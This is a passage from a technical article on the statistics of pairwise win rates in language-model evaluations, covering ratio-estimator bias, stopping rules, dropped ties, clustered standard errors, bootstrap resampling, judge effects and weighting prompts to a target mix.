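| Estimator | Estimate | Standard error | 95% confidence interval |
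|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased estimator | 528.3 | 103.8 | 321 to 736 |
| Ratio estimator | 667.8 | 27.9 | 613 to 722 |

A sample of 38 districts contains 311 schools on average. This sample missed the largest district and had 65 fewer schools than that, so the total of its scores was about a fifth too low. The unbiased estimator divides that total by 311, so its estimate is also about a fifth too low. The ratio estimator divides by the number of schools actually in the sample, which was low for the same reason, so the two shortfalls mostly cancel. Samplers accept the ratio estimator's small bias because its standard error is almost four times smaller.

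Shalabh derives that, for the ratio estimator's bias to be small, the line relating cluster totals to cluster sizes should pass through the origin. For win rates, this means that wins should rise in proportion to judgments, so that heavily judged prompts have the same win rate as the others. The ratio bias is therefore smallest when the two summaries roughly agree, and needs most attention when they differ. The lecture attributes the small bias in its example to the high correlation between cluster totals and sizes (0.977), but high correlation isn't quite sufficient. In the running example, wins and counts are perfectly correlated, and the bias is still far from negligible.

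The ratio estimator is not always more precise. In Cherry's example, a survey of men's incomes in 25 of a city's 415 blocks, the number of men on a block was only weakly correlated with the block's total income (0.30). The estimator that used the known total had a standard error of $701, against $809 for the ratio estimator. In general, the ratio estimator is more precise when the correlation between totals and sizes exceeds half the ratio of the sizes' coefficient of variation to that of the totals.

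Win rates usually satisfy this, since more judgments tend to bring more wins. They would not if A won only 4 of the 50 judgments on each popular prompt. Every prompt would then contribute exactly 4 wins, so the unbiased estimator would give the correct 24.6% from any sample, while the pooled rate would still vary with the mix of prompts.

Evaluators rarely need the second and fourth estimators. If they have every judgment in the collection, they can calculate its win rate directly. The estimators are useful when usage logs record how often people send each prompt but judges have seen only a sample of prompts. The mean demand per prompt is then known, and demand can replace $m_i$ in both formulas.

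Evaluators can also remove the bias when they sample prompts. Cherry shows that if clusters enter the sample with probability proportional to their size, the plain average of cluster means is unbiased for the average over individuals. So if an evaluator draws requests at random from a log, keeps repeats, and weights the prompt win rates equally, the average estimates the win rate on a typical request. A related method, which Mussa credits to Midzuno (1951), draws only the first cluster in proportion to size and the rest with equal probability. This makes the ratio estimator exactly unbiased.

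### Counts that depend on the verdicts

The per-prompt average is unbiased for a typical prompt if each prompt's number of verdicts is fixed before judging begins, as assumed so far. This condition fails if the verdicts determine when judging stops.

Suppose that, to save money, evaluators judge each prompt once and judge it a second time only if A loses the first judgment. Let A's true win rate be 0.5 on every prompt, with no ties.

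| Verdicts | Probability | Judgments | Wins | Prompt win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win | 0.50 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Loss, then win | 0.25 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Loss, then loss | 0.25 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.625 |

For a method that is exactly as good as its opponent, the per-prompt average has an expected value of 0.625, and adding prompts doesn't reduce this bias. The pooled rate approaches the correct value, 0.75/1.5 = 0.5, as the number of prompts grows. The per-prompt average is too high because judging stops after an early win, leaving a perfect score, but continues after an early loss, giving the method another chance to win.

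Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, prove a general formula for this kind of bias. Their setting is the multi-armed bandit, in which an experimenter repeatedly chooses which of several uncertain options to try next. For a single prompt with true win rate $\pi$, count $m$ and observed win rate $p$, the formula becomes

$$E(p)-\pi=-\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(p,m)}{E(m)}$$

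This has the same form as the bias of the ratio estimator. Here the covariance is 0.75 − 0.625 × 1.5 = −0.1875, and dividing by −1.5 gives the bias of 0.125.

The pooled rate avoids this bias because of Wald's identity, by which the expected number of wins equals the true win rate multiplied by the expected number of judgments. Evaluators decide whether to ask for another judgment before they see it, so each judgment they collect still has its usual chance of being a win. The stopping rule changes how many judgments a prompt receives, but over many prompts the ratio of total wins to total judgments still approaches the true win rate.

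Without a cap on the number of judgments, stopping at the first win would produce a larger bias. Shin and colleagues calculate the expected win rate for this rule, which is 0.693 when the true rate is 0.5. A cap reduces the bias but doesn't remove it, and *On conditional versus marginal bias in multi-armed bandits* (2020) confirms that an average is still biased upwards when a rule that stops on good results also has a cap. With a cap of two, the bias is $\pi(1-\pi)/2$, which is largest for evenly matched methods. Stopping at A's first loss instead, with the same cap, would make the bias negative and give evenly matched methods an expected win rate of 0.375.

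Adaptive rules can also bias a win rate downwards without early stopping. If an experimenter gives more trials to options that have done well so far, an option with an unlucky start gets few further trials to correct its low win rate, while a lucky start soon averages out. Shin and colleagues show that this pulls sample means below their true values.

A more common rule in annotation is to collect two judgments and add a third only if they disagree. The rule is symmetric between wins and losses, so it causes no bias at a true rate of 0.5. But the expected prompt win rate is 0.832 at a true rate of 0.8, and 0.168 at a true rate of 0.2. The per-prompt average exaggerates the lead of whichever method is better, because unanimous pairs keep their extreme scores while split pairs get another judgment.

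The same error went undetected for decades in well-known research on basketball. Gilovich, Vallone and Tversky (1985) concluded that players do not have "hot hands", meaning that a player who has just scored several times in a row is no more likely to score again. *Surprised by the Hot Hand Fallacy?* (Miller and Sanjurjo, 2018) shows that their test was biased against finding a hot hand.

Miller and Sanjurjo illustrate the bias with three flips of a fair coin. A researcher records only the flips that come straight after a head, then calculates the share of heads among them. Six of the eight possible sequences have at least one such flip, and their shares are 0, 0, 0, 1/2, 1 and 1. The average share is 5/12 rather than 1/2. Pooling gives exactly 1/2, because four of the eight recorded flips across those sequences are heads. The two results differ because a recorded head tends to lead to another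 recorded flip, so the number of recorded flips depends on the outcomes. The bias can be large even in long sequences. In 100 flips, the expected share of heads among flips that follow five heads in a row is about 0.35. When Miller and Sanjurjo corrected for the bias, the original data showed significant evidence of hot hands.

### When prompts differ

Pooling corrects the bias from the stopping rule only if A's true win rate is the same on every prompt. Suppose it is 0.9 on half the prompts and 0.1 on the other half, so its average across prompts is 0.5. Evaluators again stop at the first win or after two judgments.

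| Prompts | True win rate | Expected judgments | Expected wins | Expected prompt win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.99 | 0.945 |
| Half | 0.1 | 1.9 | 0.19 | 0.145 |
| Average | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.59 | 0.545 |

The per-prompt average is now 4.5 points too high. The pooled rate tends to 0.59/1.5, or 39.3%, which is 10.7 points too low, because A usually loses the first judgment on the harder prompts and so they receive more judgments. In general, the pooled rate under a stopping rule tends to

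$$\frac{\sum_i \pi_i\,E(m_i)}{\sum_i E(m_i)}$$

This weights each prompt by its expected count. Wald's identity still holds for each prompt separately, but the stopping rule determines the weights, and few evaluators would choose them.

A simple remedy is to use only the judgments that every prompt was certain to receive. Under this rule, those are the first judgments on each prompt, which average 0.5 in both examples, but using only them discards a third of the judgments. Under the rule that adds a third judge after a disagreement, they are the first two judgments on each prompt. It is better to fix the number of judgments per prompt in advance, or at least to make it depend on something other than the verdicts.

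Stopping rules also make the covariance identity harder to interpret. When every prompt had a true rate of 0.5, the pooled rate was still 12.5 points below the per-prompt average, so counts and observed win rates were negatively correlated. A gap between the two summaries can therefore come from real differences between prompts, the stopping rule, or both.

### Dropped ties

Dropping ties makes the number of judgments per prompt random, even when every prompt starts with the same number, because the number of decisive judgments depends on how often the judges happened to see a difference. At the live arena in San Francisco, leaving out ties and "both are bad" votes would have removed 288 of the 1,291 votes, or 22%.

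With one judgment per prompt, this matters little. Cherry analyses an election poll with the same structure. Of 1,100 voters, 775 had decided how to vote, and 250 of those (32.3%) supported the Liberals. This share is a ratio estimate because the number of decided voters is random. Its bias is at most 1.9% of its standard error, and the estimated bias is zero because the number of decided voters provides no information about which party they chose.

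Prompts with several judgments are different, because ties cluster on particular prompts. Suppose a benchmark has two equally common kinds of prompt, and each prompt receives ten judgments. On the first kind, A wins seven and loses three. On the second, A ties eight and loses two.

| Treatment of ties | First kind | Second kind | Per-prompt average | Pooled rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half a win each | 7/10 | 4/10 | 55% | 55% |
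| Dropped | 7/10 | 0/2 | 35% | 58.3% |

When ties count as half a win, every prompt has the same number of comparisons, so the two summaries are equal. Dropping the ties moves them in opposite directions and leaves them more than 23 points apart. A prompt with two narrow losses and eight ties then enters the per-prompt average as a win rate of zero, while the pooled rate gives such prompts very little weight.

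Ties also make the number of decisive judgments random, but they cause less trouble than a stopping rule. If each judgment on a given prompt has the same chance of being a tie, regardless of the others, the number of decisive judgments is unrelated to which method they favour, and the prompt win rate remains an unbiased estimate of A's share of decisive judgments. However, some prompts may have no decisive judgments at all, which leaves their win rate undefined. With two judgments per prompt and an 80% chance of a tie, this would happen to 64% of such prompts. The per-prompt average would exclude them and describe only the prompts on which judges could tell the methods apart.

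## Putting a standard error on each summary

A standard error estimates how far a summary would typically move if evaluators repeated the whole evaluation with fresh prompts and fresh judgments. The simplest formula treats every judgment as an independent coin flip. For $M$ judgments and a pooled rate $\hat R$, it is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\hat R(1-\hat R)}{M}}$$

In the running example this comes to $\sqrt{0.492\times 0.508/130}$, or 0.044. That figure is too small, because judgments on the same prompt are not independent.

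The fifty judgments on prompt 7 usually compare the same two answers, so repeating the evaluation with a different prompt in its place would change all fifty at once. The standard error therefore has to come from the variation between prompts.

### Working from prompt totals

For the per-prompt average, the standard error is the standard deviation of the prompt win rates divided by the square root of the number of prompts:

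$$\text{SE}(\bar p)=\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\sqrt{\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-\bar p)^2}$$

In the running example, the standard error is 0.185/√8, or 0.065. This formula doesn't require estimating ρ first, because the spread of the observed win rates already includes both the variation in the true win rates and the chance variation in the judgments.

The pooled rate takes more work because its numerator and denominator both vary. The standard method is linearisation, which replaces the ratio with a straight-line approximation. For each prompt, the analyst calculates a residual:

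$$e_i=m_i(p_i-\hat R)$$

This is the number of wins above or below what the pooled rate would predict for that many judgments. The clustered standard error is then

$$\text{SE}(\hat R)=\frac{1}{\bar m}\sqrt{\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{n}e_i^2}$$

Each ordinary prompt has 4 wins, compared with 2.46 expected at the pooled rate, so its residual is 1.54. Each popular prompt has 20 wins, compared with 24.62 expected, so its residual is −4.62. The squared residuals for all the prompts add up to 56.8, and the two popular prompts contribute three-quarters of that total. The resulting standard error of the pooled rate is 0.062.

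| Summary | Estimate | Standard error | 95% interval (±1.96 standard errors) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled rate, naive formula | 0.492 | 0.044 | 0.406 to 0.578 |
| Pooled rate, clustered | 0.492 | 0.062 | 0.371 to 0.614 |
| Per-prompt average | 0.700 | 0.065 | 0.572 to 0.828 |

The last two standard errors are similar, but they belong to estimates of different quantities. (Both estimates also come from the same prompts, so the gap between them needs a standard error of its own.)

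All of this assumes that the eight prompts are a sample from a larger collection. If the evaluator cares only about these eight, only the judgments contribute error, and the standard errors are about 0.056 for the per-prompt average and 0.041 for the pooled rate. Most evaluators, however, want to know how a method will do on prompts they have not tried.

### Eight prompts are too few

The multiplier of 1.96 comes from the normal distribution, which describes the average of many independent quantities. The running example has 130 judgments but only eight independent prompts.

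We can check the 95% intervals exactly on the large collection from the previous section, in which a quarter of prompts are popular. If we treat each prompt's win rate as known and draw every possible sample of eight prompts, the interval contains the right answer in 79% of samples for the pooled rate and 87% for the per-prompt average. Rutterford, Copas and Eldridge (2015), in *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials*, recommend the t-distribution when there are few clusters. With eight prompts its multiplier is 2.36, which raises the figures to 87% and 90%. No multiplier can raise them above 90%, because a tenth of samples contain no popular prompts. Every win rate in those samples is 0.80, so both standard errors are zero.

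Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found the same collapse in real results from a 20-question tool-use benchmark, where some normal intervals had no width and others extended past 0 or 100%. In their simulations with independent questions, nominal 95% intervals covered the true value only 92.5% of the time, even with 100 questions. When questions came in clusters, neither the ordinary nor the clustered standard error gave correct coverage in small samples.

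The method that worked was Bayesian. It assumes that each cluster has its own success rate, drawn from a beta distribution around an overall rate θ. A second parameter, $d$, controls how tightly the clusters' rates gather around θ, and in this model ρ equals $1/(d+1)$. The analyst draws thousands of candidate pairs of θ and $d$, weights each pair by how well it predicts the observed successes in every cluster, and takes the middle 95% of the weighted values of θ.

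Bowyer and colleagues tested their method on data simulated from the distributions it assumes, which favours it, but in further tests with other distributions it generally did no worse than the normal interval. The method also models whole successes, so ties scored as one half do not fit it, and it assumes that a prompt's win rate is unrelated to its number of judgments, which is false in the running example.

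In medical statistics, *Methods for dealing with unequal cluster sizes in cluster randomized trials* (Zhan, Xu and colleagues, 2021) reviews 79 papers on the subject. In one, by Mancl and DeRouen, tests based on the usual clustered standard errors gave false positives at up to two or three times the intended rate with only 10 unequal clusters. In another, by Leyrat and colleagues, a related method with a small-sample correction performed well with at least 30 clusters. With prompts as the clusters, 30 is therefore a bare minimum, and an evaluation needs many more if a handful of prompts hold most of the judgments.

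### Miller's formula

Clustered standard errors reached many model evaluators through Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. Miller, a researcher at Anthropic, was concerned with tests that ask several questions about one passage of text, or the same question in several languages. For $n$ questions with scores $s_{i,c}$ in clusters $c$, and an overall mean $\bar s$, the formula is

$$\text{SE}_\text{clustered}=\sqrt{\text{SE}^2_\text{naive}+\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_c\sum_i\sum_{j\ne i}(s_{i,c}-\bar s)(s_{j,c}-\bar s)}$$

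The triple sum adds the products of the deviations for every pair of questions in the same cluster. If questions in a cluster tend to be right or wrong together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. If the questions are unrelated, the products roughly cancel and the standard error stays close to the naive one.

The formula applies to win rates with prompts as the clusters and judgments as the questions. The terms for each prompt then add up to $e_i^2$, and the result matches the linearised standard error above except for a factor of $\sqrt{n/(n-1)}$, which Miller's version omits. This factor matters little with hundreds of prompts, but with eight it raises the standard error from 0.058 to 0.062. Because $\bar s$ averages over all questions, the formula is correct for a pooled rate but not for a per-prompt average.

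Miller compared the two standard errors on three tests, using results from Anthropic's models.

| Test | Questions | Clusters | Clustered error ÷ naive error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 |
| MGSM (maths in ten languages) | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 |
| RACE-H (reading) | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 |

The square of the last column is the design effect, the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance. When every cluster has $m$ members, Rutterford and colleagues give it as $1+(m-1)\rho$. MGSM has ten versions of each problem and a design effect of 3.5, so $\rho$ is about 0.28. Its 2,500 answers give the same precision as about 700 independent ones.

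These measurements are now two years old, and software has made the calculation easy, but reporting has been slower to change. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) audited recent papers that compare systems using model judges and found that only 46% to 67% reported any uncertainty.

### Resampling whole prompts

Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, describes a Python library that takes a table of scores for each item and returns confidence intervals and tests. For clustered data it uses a bootstrap, which estimates a standard error by repeatedly resampling the data. Applied to win rates, the procedure is:

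1. Draw $n$ prompts at random from the evaluation, with replacement, so that some prompts appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Keep every judgment on each prompt drawn.
3. Recompute the chosen summary.
4. Repeat several thousand times and take the standard deviation of the results.

Resampling single judgments instead would break up the clusters and reproduce the naive standard error of 0.044. For each resample, the analyst also has to recompute the summary that the evaluation reports. Resampling prompts and then pooling gives a standard error for the pooled rate, even if the evaluation reports a different summary.

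On the running example, the bootstrap gives a standard error of 0.061 for the per-prompt average, close to the formula's value. For the pooled rate it gives 0.101, far above the 0.062 from linearisation. A tenth of the resamples contain neither popular prompt and have a pooled rate of 80%, and a straight-line approximation doesn't capture jumps of that size. The leave-one-out rates used earlier to estimate the bias give 0.080. With hundreds of prompts the three methods should nearly agree, so a wide disagreement suggests that a few prompts dominate the result.

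The bootstrap can't supply variation that the sample lacks. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) tested this on GSM-Symbolic, a set of maths problems in which each template generates many variants. Across repeated draws of 100 problems, the score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from ten. Ordinary 95% intervals stayed about the same width, so their coverage fell from 99% to 51%. Resampling whole templates raised coverage to 85%.

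Qiu ran a harsher test on SWE-bench Verified, a collection of programming tasks from 12 software repositories. The clustered bootstrap interval covered the true score 53% of the time when 40 tasks came from two repositories, and never when all 40 came from one, because there was then only one cluster to resample.

Qiu's remedy is to estimate ρ from other data, such as a pilot study or earlier models' results, and widen the naive interval by the square root of the design effect. This restored coverage to between 93% and 98% for a model's average success rate on a single attempt, on the concentrated maths samples. The correction failed for a score that counts a problem as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeds, so it needs checking before anyone applies it to a new kind of score.

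Qiu's templates also show that a prompt isn't always the right cluster. If a benchmark's author wrote ten variants of each of fifty questions, the fifty questions are the independent units, and the standard error should come from the total for each question.

### Which summary is more precise

When judgment counts are unrelated to win rates, both summaries aim at the same quantity and it makes sense to ask which has the smaller error. Let $\tau^2$ be the variance of the true win rates between prompts, and $\sigma^2$ the average variance of single judgments around their prompt's true rate, so that $\rho=\tau^2/(\tau^2+\sigma^2)$. Then

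$$n\times\text{variance of the per-prompt average}=\tau^2+\sigma^2\times\text{mean}(1/m_i)$$

$$n\times\text{variance of the pooled rate}=\tau^2(1+\text{CV}^2)+\frac{\sigma^2}{\bar m}$$

where CV is the coefficient of variation of the counts. The per-prompt average gives a prompt with one noisy judgment as much weight as a prompt with fifty, which inflates the second term of its variance. The pooled rate uses every judgment equally but lets a few prompts dominate, which inflates its first term.

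In the running example, the mean of $1/m_i$ is 0.155, $1/\bar m$ is 0.062 and CV² is 1.44. For a different, hypothetical method whose win rates are unrelated to the example's counts, the table shows how many independent judgments would be as informative as the 130 collected.

| ρ | Per-prompt average | Pooled rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52 | 130 |
| 0.06 | 39 | 39 |
| 0.14 | 29 | 20 |
| 0.50 | 14 | 6 |

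The per-prompt average becomes more precise than the pooled rate once ρ exceeds about 0.06. The rough estimate of ρ for the running example was 0.14, and the real evaluations described earlier had values from 0.17 upwards, so the per-prompt average will usually be more precise when counts are this uneven. When counts vary only mildly, the crossover is near $1/(1+\bar m)$, or about 0.25 with an average of three judgments per prompt. Pooling can easily be the better choice in that case, though by a small margin.

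Rutterford and colleagues give a design effect for unequal clusters that matches the pooled column:

$$1+\left[(1+\text{CV}^2)\,\bar m-1\right]\rho$$

At ρ = 0.14, the design effect is 6.4. An evaluator who used the simpler formula with the mean count would get 3.1 and conclude that the judgments were equivalent to 41 independent ones, twice the true figure. The clustered standard error in the running example implied an even lower design effect, about 2, because the two popular prompts happen to have identical win rates and the sample therefore doesn't show how much such prompts can differ.

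Rutterford and colleagues and Zhan and colleagues both say that trial designers can ignore unequal sizes when the coefficient of variation is below 0.23. At that level, $1+\text{CV}^2$ is 1.05, so unequal sizes add at most about 5% to the variance. The running example's coefficient is 1.20. Weighting each prompt by the precision of its win rate can give a lower variance than either summary, as Kerry and Bland found in a comparison that Zhan and colleagues cite. This weighting also changes what the average represents.

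### Judges who see many prompts

Clustering by prompt accounts for correlation between judgments on the same prompt, but not between judgments by the same rater. If a rater who likes long answers judges forty prompts, that preference affects the judgments on all forty.

Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, measured the effect with data sets that record who gave each rating. In one, 123 people rated the safety of the same 350 conversations. The team simulated a model that matched human ratings and a slightly worse one with 30% of its responses randomly altered, then tested for a difference between the two. With 5,000 ratings, the p-value for accuracy was 0.019 when they resampled raters separately for each conversation and 0.045 when they drew one set of raters and used it for every conversation. In a second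 data set, raters had worked through comments in batches of 20. Accounting for the batches raised the number of ratings needed for a significant result from 500 to 2,500 on four of eight metrics.

Evaluators who use human raters should record an anonymous identifier with every judgment, and resample both raters and prompts if each rater sees many prompts. With a single model as judge, they can resample only the prompts. The standard error then measures how much the result would vary across samples of prompts with that judge, and a different judge might give a different result.

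Anand estimated how much the choice of judge matters by having four model judges compare 12 systems with a fixed opponent on 24 prompts. The judges largely agreed. With unlimited prompts, a single judge would have a reliability of 0.986, where 1 means all the variation in scores reflects real differences between systems. But the systems ranged from old models to much newer ones, and systems of similar quality are harder to tell apart. With one judge, the smallest detectable difference in win rate was 19.1 points on 30 prompts, 10.1 on 500 and 9.8 on 805.

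Anand attributes the high figures mainly to noise in wins and losses over a few hundred prompts. The paper's variance estimates suggest that the judge is the main cause, since about 9.2 points would remain even with unlimited prompts. Adding a second judge cut the 500-prompt figure to 7.5 points. The estimates are rough and come from a small experiment, but the median improvement in the 53 published win-rate comparisons that Anand collected was 7.0 points, below even the two-judge figure.

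Anand also found that a system's win rate was 8.6 points higher when the judge read its answer first. Standard errors don't include this kind of bias, so evaluators have to remove it by presenting each pair in both orders.

### Two methods on the same prompts

Evaluators usually want to know whether method A beats method B, and they have often compared both with the reference model on the same prompts. Both methods win more often on some prompts, perhaps because the reference model's answer is poor. Subtracting one method's win rate from the other's on each prompt removes this shared variation.

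For per-prompt averages, the analyst computes $d_i=p_{A,i}-p_{B,i}$ for every prompt and divides the standard deviation of the $d_i$ by $\sqrt n$. For pooled rates, the same calculation applies to

$$u_i=\frac{e_{A,i}}{\bar m_A}-\frac{e_{B,i}}{\bar m_B}$$

which allows the two methods to have different judgment counts. A bootstrap handles either case if each prompt drawn brings along the judgments on both methods.

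Miller gives the size of the gain in terms of the correlation $r$ between the two methods' scores:

$$\text{SE}_{A-B}=\sqrt{\text{SE}_A^2+\text{SE}_B^2-2\,r\,\text{SE}_A\,\text{SE}_B}$$

If each win rate has a standard error of 3 points, the difference has a standard error of 4.2 points when the scores are unrelated and 3 points when their correlation is 0.5. Pairing has then halved the variance, which is worth as much as doubling the number of prompts. (Miller's worked example with the same correlation puts the saving at a third, but this is an arithmetic slip. Correcting it lowers the example's required test size from 969 questions to 727.)

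With few prompts, a permutation test avoids the normal approximation. If A and B are equally good, each $d_i$ is as likely to be negative as positive. Chandrahas's library flips the signs at random and counts how often the average difference is at least as large as the one observed. For 12 items or fewer, it tries every combination of signs. Eight prompts have 256 combinations, so even if A beats B on all eight, the two-sided p-value can't fall below 2/256, or about 0.008.

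A paired test requires results for individual prompts, which developers often keep private. When Chandrahas re-examined nine models' published scores on the MMLU exam, only the totals were available, so the test had to be unpaired. Three of the eight gaps between models ranked next to each other were not statistically significant after a correction for 36 comparisons.

### More prompts or more judgments

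If each of $n$ prompts receives $m$ judgments, the variance of the win rate is $(\tau^2+\sigma^2/m)/n$. Adding prompts shrinks both terms, while adding judgments per prompt shrinks only the second. *Efficient design of partially nested randomized trials* makes the same point about trials, where clusters should be as small as is practical if the only aim is to minimise the total number of participants. Likewise, if new prompts cost nothing extra, it is best to collect one judgment on each.

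New prompts do usually cost something, because somebody has to write them and the models have to answer them. Rutterford and colleagues give the cluster size that minimises the variance for a fixed budget. In terms of prompts, it is

$$m^*=\sqrt{\frac{\text{cost per prompt}}{\text{cost per judgment}}\times\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}}$$

Suppose a prompt costs $10, a judgment costs $2 and ρ is 0.14. Then $m^*$ is √(5 × 6.14), or about 5.5. A budget of $2,000 gives these options for two methods of similar strength:

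| Judgments per prompt | Prompts | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 166 | 3.9 points |
| 3 | 125 | 2.9 points |
| 5 | 100 | 2.8 points |
| 10 | 66 | 2.9 points |
| 20 | 40 | 3.4 points |

Any number of judgments per prompt from three to ten is nearly as good as the optimum, so a rough guess at ρ is enough. The optimal number falls as ρ rises. Repeated verdicts from a single model can have correlations of 0.5 or more, and if a prompt and a judgment then cost the same, the optimum is one verdict per prompt. Qiu's maths templates are an extreme case, with a ρ of 0.74. Going from five to ten problems per template reduces the standard deviation by only about 2%.

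A version of Miller's sample-size formula gives the required number of prompts. With ρ at 0.14 and the usual 5% significance level, an evaluator needs about 2,180 prompts with one judgment each, or about 680 with five each, to have an 80% chance of detecting a three-point lead over the reference model. The second plan uses less than a third as many prompts but 56% more judgments.

Studies of human ratings often recommend many more ratings per item. Pandita and colleagues summarise two earlier papers from 2026, Homan and colleagues' *How Many Ratings per Item Are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* and their own *Forest vs Tree*. Both found that adding ratings per item often helped more than adding items, and *Forest vs Tree* found that 1,000 ratings in total could be enough if each item had more than ten. Many of the metrics in these studies compare the full spread of human opinion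 on each item with a model's predictions, and measuring that spread takes many ratings. A win rate is a plain average, so errors on single prompts tend to cancel out. Even in Pandita and colleagues' newer study, the best number of ratings per item varied widely. Accuracy needed 40 ratings per conversation in the safety data but only one per comment in the toxic-comment data.

Anand's results support using several judges per prompt for a different reason. When model judges scored answers to MT-Bench questions on a scale, the best use of 120 calls was 30 questions with four judges, and the best use of 1,080 was 108 questions with ten. In every case, adding another judge was better than asking the same one twice. The formula for $m^*$ leaves this out because it assumes that judges' errors on different prompts are unrelated. Pairwise comparisons probably need fewer judges, since Anand's judges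 disagreed far less when choosing between two answers than when scoring one.

### When equal counts remove the problem

When every prompt has the same number of judgments, the two summaries are equal, as are their standard errors, and the ratio bias disappears. Equal counts are also efficient because, for a given number of prompts and judgments, they minimize both the mean of $1/m_i$ and the coefficient of variation of the counts.

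This works only if the counts are still equal when the analyst computes the summary, so evaluators should score ties as one half instead of dropping them, and repeat failed calls to a model judge where they can. Even with equal counts, the naive formula gives a standard error that is too small. With five judgments per prompt and ρ = 0.14, the design effect is 1.56, so the true standard error is 25% larger than the naive one.

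Equal numbers of judgments per prompt also give each prompt equal weight, so the win rate describes a typical prompt. An evaluator who wants the win rate on a typical request can instead sample requests from a usage log. Requests that repeat the same prompt then belong in one cluster, so cluster sizes are unequal again and the standard error needs the clustered formula, even if every request has the same number of judgments.

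## Weighting prompts unequally on purpose

The per-prompt average and the pooled rate are both weighted averages of the prompt win rates. If prompt $i$ has weight $w_i$, the general form is

$$\hat\theta=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,p_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i}$$

Setting every $w_i$ to 1 gives the per-prompt average, and setting $w_i=m_i$ gives the pooled rate. Only the ratios between weights matter, since multiplying all of them by the same factor leaves the result unchanged. In the running example, a popular prompt counts the same as an ordinary one in the per-prompt average and ten times as much in the pooled rate. As this ratio rises from 1 to 10, the win rate falls from 70% to 49.2%.

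Statistical software often takes one row per judgment, with a weight for each row. Each row's weight is $w_i/m_i$, because the prompt's weight $w_i$ is split equally among its $m_i$ judgments. Equal row weights give the pooled rate, and row weights of $1/m_i$ give the per-prompt average. Kahan and colleagues recommend the same two analyses for the participant and cluster averages in trials.

If the weights don't depend on the verdicts, the clustered standard error becomes

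$$\text{SE}(\hat\theta)=\frac{1}{\sum w_i}\sqrt{\frac{n}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i^2\,(p_i-\hat\theta)^2}$$

which reduces to the two earlier formulas when $w_i$ is 1 or $m_i$.

### Matching a known mix of uses

A benchmark's mix of prompts seldom matches that of the setting an evaluator cares about. Post-stratification corrects for this after judging. The evaluator sorts the prompts into categories, averages the prompt win rates within each category, and then averages the category results, weighting each by its category's share of the target population. If category $c$ has a share $q_c$ of the target and the benchmark contains $n_c$ prompts from it, each of those prompts has weight $q_c/n_c$.

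Suppose the ordinary prompts in the running example are about coding, the popular ones are about letters, and usage logs show that 75% of requests concern letters. Each coding prompt has weight 0.25/6, or 0.042, and each letter prompt has weight 0.75/2, or 0.375. A's win rate is 0.25 × 0.80 + 0.75 × 0.40, or 50%. This is close to the pooled rate by coincidence, because the calculation doesn't use the judgment counts.

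The same method can correct for prompts missing from a benchmark. *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025) tests language models on prompts rewritten in the styles of different personas. Some prompts had no successful rewrite, and success varied with difficulty, so the new set could contain too many easy questions. The researchers measured each original prompt's difficulty by the models' average score on it. They sorted the prompts into ten groups of similar difficulty and weighted each group by its share of the original data set.

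Win rates need a similar correction when a judge fails on some prompts. Suppose a benchmark has 50 easy prompts and 50 hard ones, and the judge returns readable verdicts on 45 of the easy prompts but only 15 of the hard ones. If A wins 80% of the time on easy prompts and 50% on hard ones, the plain average over the remaining 60 prompts is 72.5%. Weighting the two groups equally, as in the original benchmark, gives 65%.

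That figure is right only if the 15 hard prompts with verdicts resemble the 35 without. If the judge failed mainly on long answers, and A does worse when its answers are long, the corrected figure is still too high. A few prompts from a small category can also dominate the weighted result. In the letters example, two prompts supply 60% of the weighted wins and three-quarters of the total weight. A category with no prompts can't be weighted at all, so the evaluator has to merge it with another or leave it out of the target.

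Since the target mix fixes how much each category counts, only the variation within categories contributes to the standard error. If $s_c$ is the standard deviation of the prompt win rates in category $c$, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\sum_c \frac{q_c^2\,s_c^2}{n_c}}$$

Hait gives the classical rule for minimising this kind of error on a fixed budget, which is to make $n_c$ proportional to $q_c\,s_c$ divided by the square root of the cost per prompt. If the categories are equally variable and cost the same per prompt, the evaluator should sample them in proportion to the target mix, which makes all the weights equal.

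### Undoing uneven sampling

If an evaluator knows the probability $s_i$ that each prompt $i$ was selected for the benchmark, they can use inverse-probability weighting, which gives the prompt a weight of $1/s_i$. A prompt with a 2% chance of selection therefore represents 50 prompts.

Suppose a file contains 60 different coding prompts and 100 different letter prompts, and a team samples 10% of the coding prompts and 2% of the letter prompts. It gets six coding prompts and two letter prompts, as in the running example, with weights of 10 and 50. The estimated win rate on a typical prompt in the file is

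$$\frac{6\times10\times0.80+2\times50\times0.40}{6\times10+2\times50}=\frac{88}{160}=0.55$$

For the win rate on a typical request, the team would multiply each weight by the prompt's demand, giving $D_i/s_i$.

The method requires every prompt in the target population to have a known, nonzero chance of selection. On a public arena, nobody knows how likely a given user is to vote. An evaluator could estimate these probabilities, but any errors in the estimates would carry over into the win rate.

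Correct weights can still produce an unreliable win rate if a few are very large. A prompt with a 0.1% chance of selection has a weight of 1,000. Most samples would miss it, and in a small sample that included it, that one prompt would largely determine the result.

### Correcting adaptive prompt selection

In an adaptive evaluation, the selection probabilities change as verdicts come in. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, who work mainly at Google Research, correct for this with importance weights. Their target win rate gives each prompt $x$ a fixed share $p(x)$ of the total weight. (This $p(x)$ is a target share, not the prompt win rate $p_i$.) To compare two models, their procedure repeats these steps:

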